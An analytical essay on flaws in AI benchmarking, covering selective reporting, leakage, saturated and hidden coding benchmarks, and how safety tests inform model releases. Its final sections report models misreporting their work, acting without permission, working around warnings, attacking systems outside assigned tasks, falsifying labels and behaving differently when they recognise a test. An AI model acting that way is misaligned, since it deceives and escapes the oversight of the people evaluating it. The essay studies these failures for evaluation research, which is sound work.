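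McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the comparisons were fair. A standard method can give a rough answer quickly or a precise answer slowly, so a fair test compares it with the neural network at equal accuracy or equal running time. The standard method must also be efficient. Of the 76 papers in which the neural network won, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. The researchers repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, which beat the neural networks in seven. One network had been 24 times faster than the original standard method but was ten times slower than the stronger one. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so their failure rate may not apply to the rest.

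To look for unreported failures, the review also compared the 76 papers with a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard methods at this task. In the first group, 80% of abstracts mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to standard methods, compared with 8% in the second.

That contrast is partly an artefact, because the review included the 76 papers only if they compared speed. Seven papers in the second group also compared speed, and five of those (71%) mentioned the comparison in the abstract, close to the 80% in the first group. The other 53 papers never reported how their method's speed compared. This is better evidence of selective reporting, although some researchers may have left the comparison out because the answer was already well known.

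Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, looked at a different error, leakage, in which a model's measured accuracy relies on a relationship that won't exist in real use. For instance, a model might predict high blood pressure from patient records that already list drugs for high blood pressure. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. This count of known cases doesn't measure what share of papers has the problem.

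They also examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine learning models were much better at this than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Every such claim in their review depended on leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast prediction contests, where an impartial organiser keeps the test data from the contestants, with most scientific studies, where the researcher has the whole dataset while building the model. A company that tests its own language model on a public benchmark such as MMLU is in the same position as the researcher.

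Claims about new machine learning methods have also failed on closer inspection. Hullman and colleagues cite work on generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, showing that the differences reported in earlier papers mostly disappeared when all the methods were tuned enough. The new methods had looked better because their inventors had tuned them more carefully than the rival methods.

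*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 practices that can make language model results misleading or hard to reproduce. Many of them, such as not reporting failures or choosing the evaluation software after seeing the results, have close equivalents in psychology. One example is Google's launch of Gemini, which compared the model's score on GSM8K, based on a majority vote among 32 answers, with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without such a vote. Leech and colleagues judge that many of the practices can happen by accident. They don't estimate how common the practices are or how much they inflate scores.

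### Where the comparison breaks down

Selecting among models, unlike selecting among studies, has a benefit. A company that keeps the best of 20 checkpoints usually gives its customers a better model, while a psychologist who hides 19 null results only makes the record less accurate.

Leech and colleagues similarly distinguish scientific from commercial aims. A business might reasonably train on test data if that produced a better product, but they object to presenting the resulting score as scientific evidence.

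Models are also easier to retest than people. The Open Science Collaboration needed years and hundreds of researchers to repeat 100 studies. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and run it on new questions, often within a day, and the model will be exactly the one its developer tested. This is harder with models that companies offer only online. Leech and colleagues cite a study of 63 commercial AI services in which the performance of more than 60% changed substantially over time. Retesting a fixed model also checks only how well it performs. Checking whether a new training method improved the model requires training it again with and without the method, which few outsiders can afford for a large model.

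Replications have turned out differently in the two fields. In psychology, effects shrank by half on average when studies were repeated. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, accuracy fell sharply, but the ranking of models barely changed, and the newer models' lead over the older ones grew slightly in percentage points. Hullman and colleagues write that, in the rare cases where researchers have drawn a new sample to check a benchmark result, the original claims have not held up. For ImageNet, that is true of the accuracies but not of the rankings. The evidence from generative adversarial networks and the disagreement among language model benchmarks are reasons not to assume that rankings hold up in every comparison.

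One reason for the difference may be that the two fields make different kinds of claim. Hullman and colleagues describe psychology as mainly a search for explanations. A psychologist may infer from a small experiment that thinking about old age makes people in general behave as if they were older. Machine learning mainly aims to predict, and its standard method includes testing models on data they haven't seen. A claim that one model beats another on such data is narrower than most claims in psychology, and easier to get right.

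But developers usually go beyond the narrow claim and describe a model that answers more questions as better at reasoning or reading, which is a claim about why it succeeds. Hullman and colleagues point out that a model can do well on a "reading comprehension" test without using the passage. They also argue that many benchmark claims are almost impossible to refute, because nobody has specified the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. Without that specification, a developer can dismiss any disappointing result on a new test by saying that the test measures something else.

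Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, put more weight on the similarities. Both fields study complicated systems that often surprise researchers. Machine learning researchers are better than psychologists were at sharing data and code, but rerunning the same code shows only that a result repeats. Establishing a conclusion requires testing the idea independently and by other means. Bell and Kampman accept that machine learning is more applied than psychology. Their argument is strongest for papers that claim to explain why a method works, and weaker for a company deciding which checkpoint to sell.

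### Which reforms carry over

Registered reports would suit research on new training methods. Bell and Kampman recommend them, as do McGreivy and Hakim. A conference could review a plan to compare a new method with well-tuned older ones, and accept the paper before anyone knew the results. Reviewers could also point out a weak comparison before the team used its computing budget. Registered reports would have little effect on launch announcements, because companies can publish good results and withhold bad ones without anyone's approval.

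A company could instead preregister its evaluation by publishing the plan before the final test. Heron's developer would list all forty benchmarks, the test settings, the rival models and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Readers could then see which 28 results were missing. Leech and colleagues consider evaluation easier to preregister than model design, which is less predictable. For the design stage, Bell and Kampman suggest that the developer state in advance which settings it will search or which search algorithm it will use. They acknowledge that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational research.

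Preregistration is also easier to get round with a public benchmark. A psychologist can register a plan before any data exist, but the questions in MMLU have been available for years. A company could test Heron in private and then register a plan chosen to make it look good. Preregistration is therefore useful only if the developer cannot take the test beforehand. Hullman and colleagues also stress, in their discussion of psychology, that preregistration doesn't make a noisy test more precise.

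A sound evaluation also doesn't have to settle on one analysis in advance. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, Gelman (2018) does not favour a single preregistered comparison. Bell and Kampman recommend a multiverse analysis, in which researchers report the results of all reasonable choices. If Heron beats Egret with nearly every prompt and harness, readers can trust the ranking more than if it wins with only one combination. ARC Prize's table of Astra's scores, with two harnesses and six levels of effort, is a small example. For a large benchmark, the main obstacle is the cost of running the model so many times.

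Publishing every submission would solve the file-drawer problem and let readers correct the winning score for luck. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that publishing failures has become practical for science in general because language models can search huge numbers of records quickly. Researchers used to ignore unpublished failures because finding a relevant one took longer than trying the idea again. Lee cites work in chemistry in which training on failed reactions improved a model's predictions, and proposes separating sound experiments that found nothing from badly designed ones. The paper outlines experiments to test its wider argument but does not run them.

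Publishing every benchmark score gives developers feedback they can overfit to, a drawback that full publication doesn't have in psychology. The Ladder withholds most scores for this reason. Kaggle avoids the problem by publishing its private scores only after the contest ends.

Machine learning researchers have already tried some of these reforms. By 2021, according to Bell and Kampman, major conferences had hosted several workshops that accepted only preregistered papers. Researchers had also introduced non-binding reproducibility checklists. A fair way to measure the workshops' effect would be to compare how often preregistered and ordinary papers report that the new method won, much as Scheel and colleagues did in psychology. There is evidence from psychology that even a mild incentive can change behaviour. After one journal began awarding badges for open practices, the share of its papers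 with public data rose from 3% to 39%. Public data makes errors easier to find but doesn't by itself stop researchers from selecting which results to report.

Independent testing has the best record so far. It exposed the weak comparisons in fluid dynamics and the leakage in research on civil wars, and it confirmed the ranking of ImageNet models. Outside organisers can also plan for it from the start. McGreivy and Hakim recommend challenge problems like CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. They want funding agencies to pay scientists to set problems that existing methods cannot solve, or can solve only with great effort, and whose answers others can check. Such a contest either has an agreed standard for comparison or doesn't need one, so entrants cannot win by comparing their method with a weak one.

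## Hidden and renewed tests

Some benchmark organisers keep their questions secret and others replace them every few months, to limit how far developers can practise on a benchmark in private. Some also reveal little about the kinds of task a test contains. These measures make scores harder to inflate, but they can make it harder for outsiders to check the tests.

### What each design prevents

| Design | Memorising the items | Selection and repeated feedback | Training for the task | Main cost |
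|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | Possible | Possible without limit | Possible | Scores are the easiest to inflate |
| Hidden items | Prevented unless items leak | Possible wherever developers see scores | Possible | Outsiders can't check the items |
| Regularly renewed items | Prevented for items newer than the training data | Limited, because luck with old items doesn't carry over | Possible | Scores from different editions are hard to compare |
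| Hidden items and hidden design | Prevented unless items leak | Possible wherever developers see scores | Limited until developers work out what the test contains | Outsiders can't tell what the test measures |

Hiding the questions does not prevent the winner's curse or the coin-flipping attack, because both need only the scores. An organiser can reduce the damage by returning less information, as the Ladder does.

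Renewing a test's questions removes the effect of luck on the winner's score if the organiser retests the chosen candidate on the next edition. New questions also expose memorisation. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an informal check from 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones (*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*). But a developer can still train for the type of question, because next month's law questions will resemble this month's.

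A developer that doesn't know whether a test covers law or chemistry has to prepare for both. But readers don't know either, so they can't judge what a high score means. Under any of these designs, a company can withhold a bad result unless the organiser publishes the scores.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. This must pass tests the model can't see, which the project's programmers wrote for their fix, without breaking anything that worked before.

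Those programmers wanted to check one particular change, so other changes that work sometimes fail their tests. One test could be passed only by producing a warning message whose exact wording was not in the bug report. OpenAI therefore asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them saw a serious problem. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified on August 13, 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) already warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

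On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

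| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the solution that the description leaves open | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't request | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one faulty task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't include that name. A correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.

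The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so the leading models had less than three points left to gain. The true limit is uncertain, because a model can pass some faulty tasks by guessing well. OpenAI also chose the 138 tasks it audited because a model had struggled with them, so the audit would have missed most tests that are too lenient.

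OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so from the task's identifier alone. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this affected, so it's unclear how much it raised their scores.

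The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since contamination can make rivals, especially open-source ones, look better than they are. But OpenAI's evidence of contamination includes its own model, and anyone can compare the published examples with the original fixes.

### The successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, made the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted it for its own dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages.

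OpenAI retracted the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when it published another audit. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

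A model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points by the first count, or 14.4 by the second, came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of these tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass, but they make up only 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. To pass the others, the model must have correctly guessed or remembered requirements that the prompt left out or got wrong. OpenAI's earlier contamination check had found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

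By late 2026, no single test had become dominant. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports results on FrontierCode 2.0, a test made by Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin. Several other new tests keep much of their material private.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is a direct response to faults in earlier tests. It has 100 tasks that engineers wrote specifically for it, 24 of them public. Each grader must give a reference solution full marks and untouched code zero. For nearly half the tasks, it must also correctly judge trial solutions, including valid alternatives and deliberate attempts to trick it. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, though the gap isn't statistically significant. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, which puts the models used in the selection at a disadvantage.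 Later models may therefore score a few points higher simply because they have different weaknesses.

Replit, whose customers build software by giving instructions to an AI agent, uses the ViBench 2.0 benchmark to select models for its platform. In the benchmark, an agent builds a complete web product over many feature requests, and the build passes only if everything works. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports that the three strongest models pass up to 98% of individual checks but deliver a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Over three releases of one model family, the pass rate on the eight public products rose from 3% to 53%. Another nine products are hidden, so Replit can check whether such gains extend beyond the public ones.

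The company Specific Labs went further and licensed private code from real businesses for its test. In its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the top score, 38.8%. Eight setups made 640 attempts in total, but the test has only ten tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could give the top score a standard error as large as 15 points.

### Whether hidden tests last longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at ICML, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They took most of them from the reports of major developers, and they required up-to-date scores for several models. Their definition has two parts: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark allows. They computed an index from the best score *s*<sub>1</sub>, the fifth-best score *s*<sub>5</sub> and the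 number of items *n*:

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\big[s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)\big]/\sqrt n}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

*R* compares the spread of the top five scores with the uncertainty in them. *S* is close to 1 when the spread is small relative to the uncertainty, and values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The rate was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those older than five years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, and those written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between the 56 public and four private benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it.

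The count of 29 depends heavily on an unusual choice in the formula. An ordinary standard error would divide by *n*, but the index divides by √*n*, which treats a 500-item test as if it had 22 items. The researchers did this to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. On MATH-500, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.14, in the range they call low. When they checked this choice, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

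The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a solved test from one on which all the leading models are stuck well below a perfect score. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which has an index of 0.77, both add questions regularly. Adding questions can't separate models that have all mastered the current level of difficulty unless the new ones are harder.

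Four private benchmarks are also too few for a useful comparison. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference in saturation rates would not have been statistically significant, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values is more sensitive but would still miss a moderate difference. The study also observed each benchmark only once, so it didn't directly measure how fast any of them saturated.

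Secrecy would still be useful even if a precise finding showed that hidden and public tests saturate equally fast, because its purpose is to keep scores accurate, not low. Suppose the best models saturate two equally difficult tests, one public and one hidden, scoring 97% on both. Memorised answers may account for part of the public score, while the hidden score is good evidence that the models can do the tasks.

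Real progress saturates tests too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Astra had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in its training data. Akhtar and colleagues agree that when a valid test saturates, it can mean models have mastered the task. A better way to measure the benefit of secrecy is to compare the same models on public and hidden questions of the same kind, as the study of Kaggle competitions did.

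### When the test changes but the name doesn't

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 61 for that model on September 3. On November 17, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the same model at about 57 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, five points higher. The index had probably moved to a new version in between, since Lambert's *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) discussed version five in late October. Comparing the two models' launch scores would therefore suggest that OpenAI had gained about one point instead of five.

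An organiser can avoid this by retesting older models on each new edition, but that costs money and becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model. Good new questions are also scarce. Lambert writes that it is much clearer how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to extract more information from old questions instead. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. They then asked an AI judge to compare pairs of correct solutions, including the reasoning and tool use, from newer and older models. From these comparisons they predicted how well the newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error was about a fifth of what it would have been if they had assumed that newer models were no better on average than the previous half-year's.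 That assumption is easy to improve on when models keep getting better, but the judge-based predictions were no more accurate in four of ten periods in maths and science. They also underestimated the first reasoning models. If companies began to advertise such ratings, developers would have a reason to train models to produce solutions that impress the judge.

### Secret questions with a published design

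Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content and its design. The content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They argue that organisers should keep the content secret and publish the design, and they compare five existing tests with this ideal.

| Test | Content | Design |
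|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admission test | Secret | Detailed specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by the US standards agency NIST | Secret | Published protocols, error analyses and reports on demographic bias |
| Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Secret | Broad categories and general method published, details withheld |
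| Chatbot Arena | New requests from visitors, with a public rating formula | Mostly open |
| Stanford's HELM | Almost all public | Fully documented |

Their case for secrecy comes from economic theory. In a model they cite by Braverman and Garg, scoring needs some randomness to get the most accurate classification for the effort that participants spend on manipulation. A hidden test that keeps changing provides such randomness, because developers can't predict their exact scores. In another model, by Ederer and colleagues, people who don't know how much each criterion counts spread their effort across all of them. Hiding the weights can work better than any transparent scheme if participants dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the organiser does. A company willing to take risks might still concentrate on one criterion.

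The paper contains no experiment and relies on the theory and the five cases. It is also unclear about whether scoring rules should be public. Truong and colleagues count the method of combining scores as content and criticise Arena for using a fixed, public formula that companies can target. Yet they also count how scores are derived as part of the design, which they want organisers to disclose. An organiser could publish the general method and hide the exact weights, but could then adjust those weights to favour a client without anyone noticing.

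They also point out that testing a model over the internet sends every hidden question to its developer, who may store them all, whereas a student who takes the SAT remembers only a few. SEAL limits this risk by blocking models that may have seen its prompts before. NIST has companies submit their face recognition software, so its test images can stay with the agency, but AI companies are less willing to hand over their best models.

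### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

The faults in SWE-bench Verified remained after three developers had screened each task and the public had used the test heavily for 18 months. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Pro, a rival organisation's test, because it could read the tasks. Only the owner of a hidden test can find any similar faults in it, and an owner who sells access or publicity has little reason to look for them.

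Publishing a sample of a hidden test's items helps outsiders check the test. If outside engineers found no faults in the 24 public tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE, and those tasks were a random sample, the engineers could be 95% confident that at most ten of all 100 tasks were faulty, far fewer than in SWE-bench Pro. Comparing a model's scores on the public and hidden tasks could also reveal contamination, but with so few tasks, a gap of up to about 20 points could be due to chance.

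Secrecy also gives an advantage to anyone close to the test's owner. Scale AI sells training data to developers whose models it ranks, and Truong and colleagues worry that this data may resemble the test. Its clients would then be better prepared than their rivals even if no question leaked. A government agency such as NIST has no commercial stake in which company wins. Replit's commercial interest favours an accurate benchmark, since a misleading one could lead it to choose a worse model for its own customers.

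Outsiders have the least evidence for judging a score when the developer both writes the hidden test and reports its own result. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for its predecessor, but gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had checked the tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail that records how reviewers checked the benchmark, what they removed, any unstated requirements in its tests, and the precautions against leaks. Developers would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

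The maintainers of a hidden test can't publish all of this without revealing some of its content, but an independent auditor could inspect the items in confidence and publish the number of faults. Public tests don't have this problem. OpenAI released its reviewers' judgements on every task it screened in 2024, but Ganhotra points out that it didn't do so for either of its 2026 audits. If it released the judgements for SWE-bench Pro, anyone could recalculate existing results on the roughly 500 tasks that OpenAI did not find broken.

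## Safety tests that decide which models are released

Developers also test how models behave, for example whether they report their work honestly and stop when they lack permission to continue. Companies can use the results to decide whether to release a model. An inflated coding score may give customers a weaker model than they expected, but an inflated safety score may lead a company to release a model that it should have withheld.

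### The model OpenAI withheld

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

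Seven weeks later, on November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the safety of the next version. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's overview. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it), but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It used this result to change the model as well as to judge it, adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

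The overview compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the withheld model. It doesn't explain whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of GPT-6.1 or came from a separate training run, or whether OpenAI used the failed tests in training. The pass mark is also unclear. GPT-6.2 Astra got worse at one kind of honesty and was still released, so a decline in honesty doesn't automatically block a release.

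A model that passes a safety test on its first attempt provides better evidence of safety than one that fails and is then trained by its developer until it passes.

### Rejecting models and training them to pass

Suppose Heron's developer could produce 1,000 candidate models, of which 200 are bad, meaning they would deceive users unacceptably often. The developer's honesty test flags 90% of bad candidates and mistakenly flags 10% of good ones. The developer can discard every candidate that fails, or it can use the test in training. In the worst case, training teaches bad candidates to pass without making them any more honest, until the test flags only 10% of them.

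| Use of the test | Bad candidates that pass | Good candidates that pass | Bad share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection only | 20 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 2.7% |
| Training, worst case | 180 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 20% |

With rejection, the test removes most of the bad candidates. After the worst kind of training, a pass carries no information, and the bad share is the same as if nobody had tested anything. Bayes' rule separates the two quantities involved:

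$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds that a candidate is bad before the test, here 1 to 4. The second factor is 1/9 under rejection, which lowers the odds to 1 to 36. In the worst case of training, the second factor rises to 1.

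In 2025, alignment researchers debated how far training a model against a safety test differs in practice from using the test only to discard models that fail. The argument for a difference is that a bad model that fails a test may need only a small change to its parameters to pass, and training makes such changes. Penalising failure during training may therefore teach the model to pass long before it makes the model honest. Discarding a failed model puts no such pressure on the next one.

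If each new candidate is an independent attempt, the share of bad models among those that pass stays at 2.7%, no matter how many candidates the developer discards first. The winner's curse, by contrast, grows with the number of candidates.

### When rejection becomes a slow form of training

Real candidates are not independent, because one company usually builds them from similar data with similar methods. At the opposite extreme, suppose Heron's training recipe has a 20% chance of making every candidate bad and an 80% chance of making every candidate good. If the test's errors are independent across candidates, earlier failures are evidence that the candidate that finally passes is also bad.

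| Results so far | Chance it is bad, independent candidates | Chance it is bad, one shared recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Fail, pass | 2.7% | 20% |
| Fail, fail, pass | 2.7% | 69% |

Actual development lies somewhere between the two columns. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure is therefore some evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, but how much depends on what OpenAI changed. A company that published only the final pass would omit the results readers most need to interpret it.

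When a model fails a safety test, developers read records of what it did, work out what went wrong and change the training data before trying again. After enough rounds, this is training on the test, done by people instead of an algorithm. As with ordinary benchmarks, developers learn far less about the test from a pass or fail result than from full records of every failure.

Suppose Heron's developer retrains the 260 candidates that failed, 180 of them bad and 80 good, until they all pass. If retraining makes half of the bad ones honest and only teaches the other half to pass, 110 of the 1,000 candidates are still bad, or 11%. Discarding the failures leaves 2.7% of the remaining candidates bad. To match that, retraining would have to make about 96% of the 180 bad ones honest.

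Training on a safety test can still be the better choice, because it can change the first factor in the formula, the share of candidates that are bad, as well as the second. If training reduced that share from 20% to 2%, the developer would be better off than if it had rejected models that failed the test, even though the test had become useless. Repeatedly discarding large models is also expensive.

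The developer can't easily tell which result the training has produced. Once the test flags 10% of bad candidates and 10% of good ones, 90% of candidates pass whether the bad share is 2% or 20%. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs another test that played no part in the training and doesn't share the first test's blind spots. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* notes that iterating or training against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is. Researchers could measure this by training a model against one detection method and checking how much worse other methods become at finding the remaining bad behaviour.

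An outside tester could also limit the feedback by returning only a verdict, much as the Ladder does. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision.

### Tests that resemble the training

The most detailed public example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In an update before the launch, OpenAI said it had trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, which is also what many of the card's tests measure. A few days after the launch, the company revised the card to explain how these tests relate to training. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows show results at maximum reasoning effort.

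| Test | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra | Relation to Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review | Persisting after a second model has blocked an action | 5% | 0% | Built after training |
| Warnings | Working around an access or policy warning | 64% | 19% | Built after training |
| Planted targets | Attacking a system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% | No matching exercises, but training penalised cheating on other tasks |
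| Office work, with standard instructions | Unintended outcomes such as data leaks | 8.0% | 3.0% | Trained to follow these instructions |
| Replayed coding tasks | A flag for serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% | Past requests from OpenAI's own staff |

Building a test after training ensures that the model hasn't practised on its items, but it doesn't rule out training on the test task.

Astra improved most, in relative terms, on the automated review and the planted targets, where its failures fell to zero. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after earlier models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and cited it in the launch announcement to support calling Astra its most aligned model. Astra improved least on the replayed coding tasks, which are closest to ordinary use. This pattern would be expected if safety training had mostly fixed the kinds of failure OpenAI already knew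 about.

The coding result may understate the improvement, however, because some flags are probably false alarms, which would affect both models and narrow the gap between them. Astra also had only 34 flags and Sol 73 across 54,218 tasks, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 69%, allowing for chance alone.

Another bias comes from how OpenAI chose some test items. It built one set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and generated jailbreak prompts with programs instructed to defeat past models. As on ExpertCrowd-SWE, a new model could score better on both simply by having different weaknesses. OpenAI describes the older models' lower jailbreak scores as expected. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from a program that had supplied no training data. This is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar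 attacks, but it doesn't correct for choosing prompts that older models were likely to fail.

Tests by groups outside OpenAI gave mixed results. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But when the UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's score of zero on the planted targets therefore didn't mean that it would always stay within its task.

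Even a representative test can miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks has a 95% chance of completing 500 test runs without a single failure. Readers need to know the number of runs to judge a low failure rate, but OpenAI doesn't always publish that number. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune that the card doesn't even give the number of items in an internal test of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

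### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This makes tests less effective for rejecting bad models as well as for training, since a bad model that behaves well only during tests can pass without having trained on them. Suppose half of the 200 bad candidates recognise the honesty test and then pass it as often as good ones do. The test then flags only half of the bad candidates, and the proportion of bad models among those that pass rises from 2.7% to 12%.

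Researchers measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested mainly by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) reports 29% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though rates from different sets of tests aren't directly comparable. According to the overview that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

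Recognition was less common in the replayed coding tasks, which use real conversations and simulated responses from software tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI also asked a model to tell each replay from the real record. The model mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

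To check whether Astra behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown signs of recognising a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, up from 53% fewer before the removal. This is good evidence that recognition expressed in writing doesn't explain the improvement. The check can't rule out recognition that a model never writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

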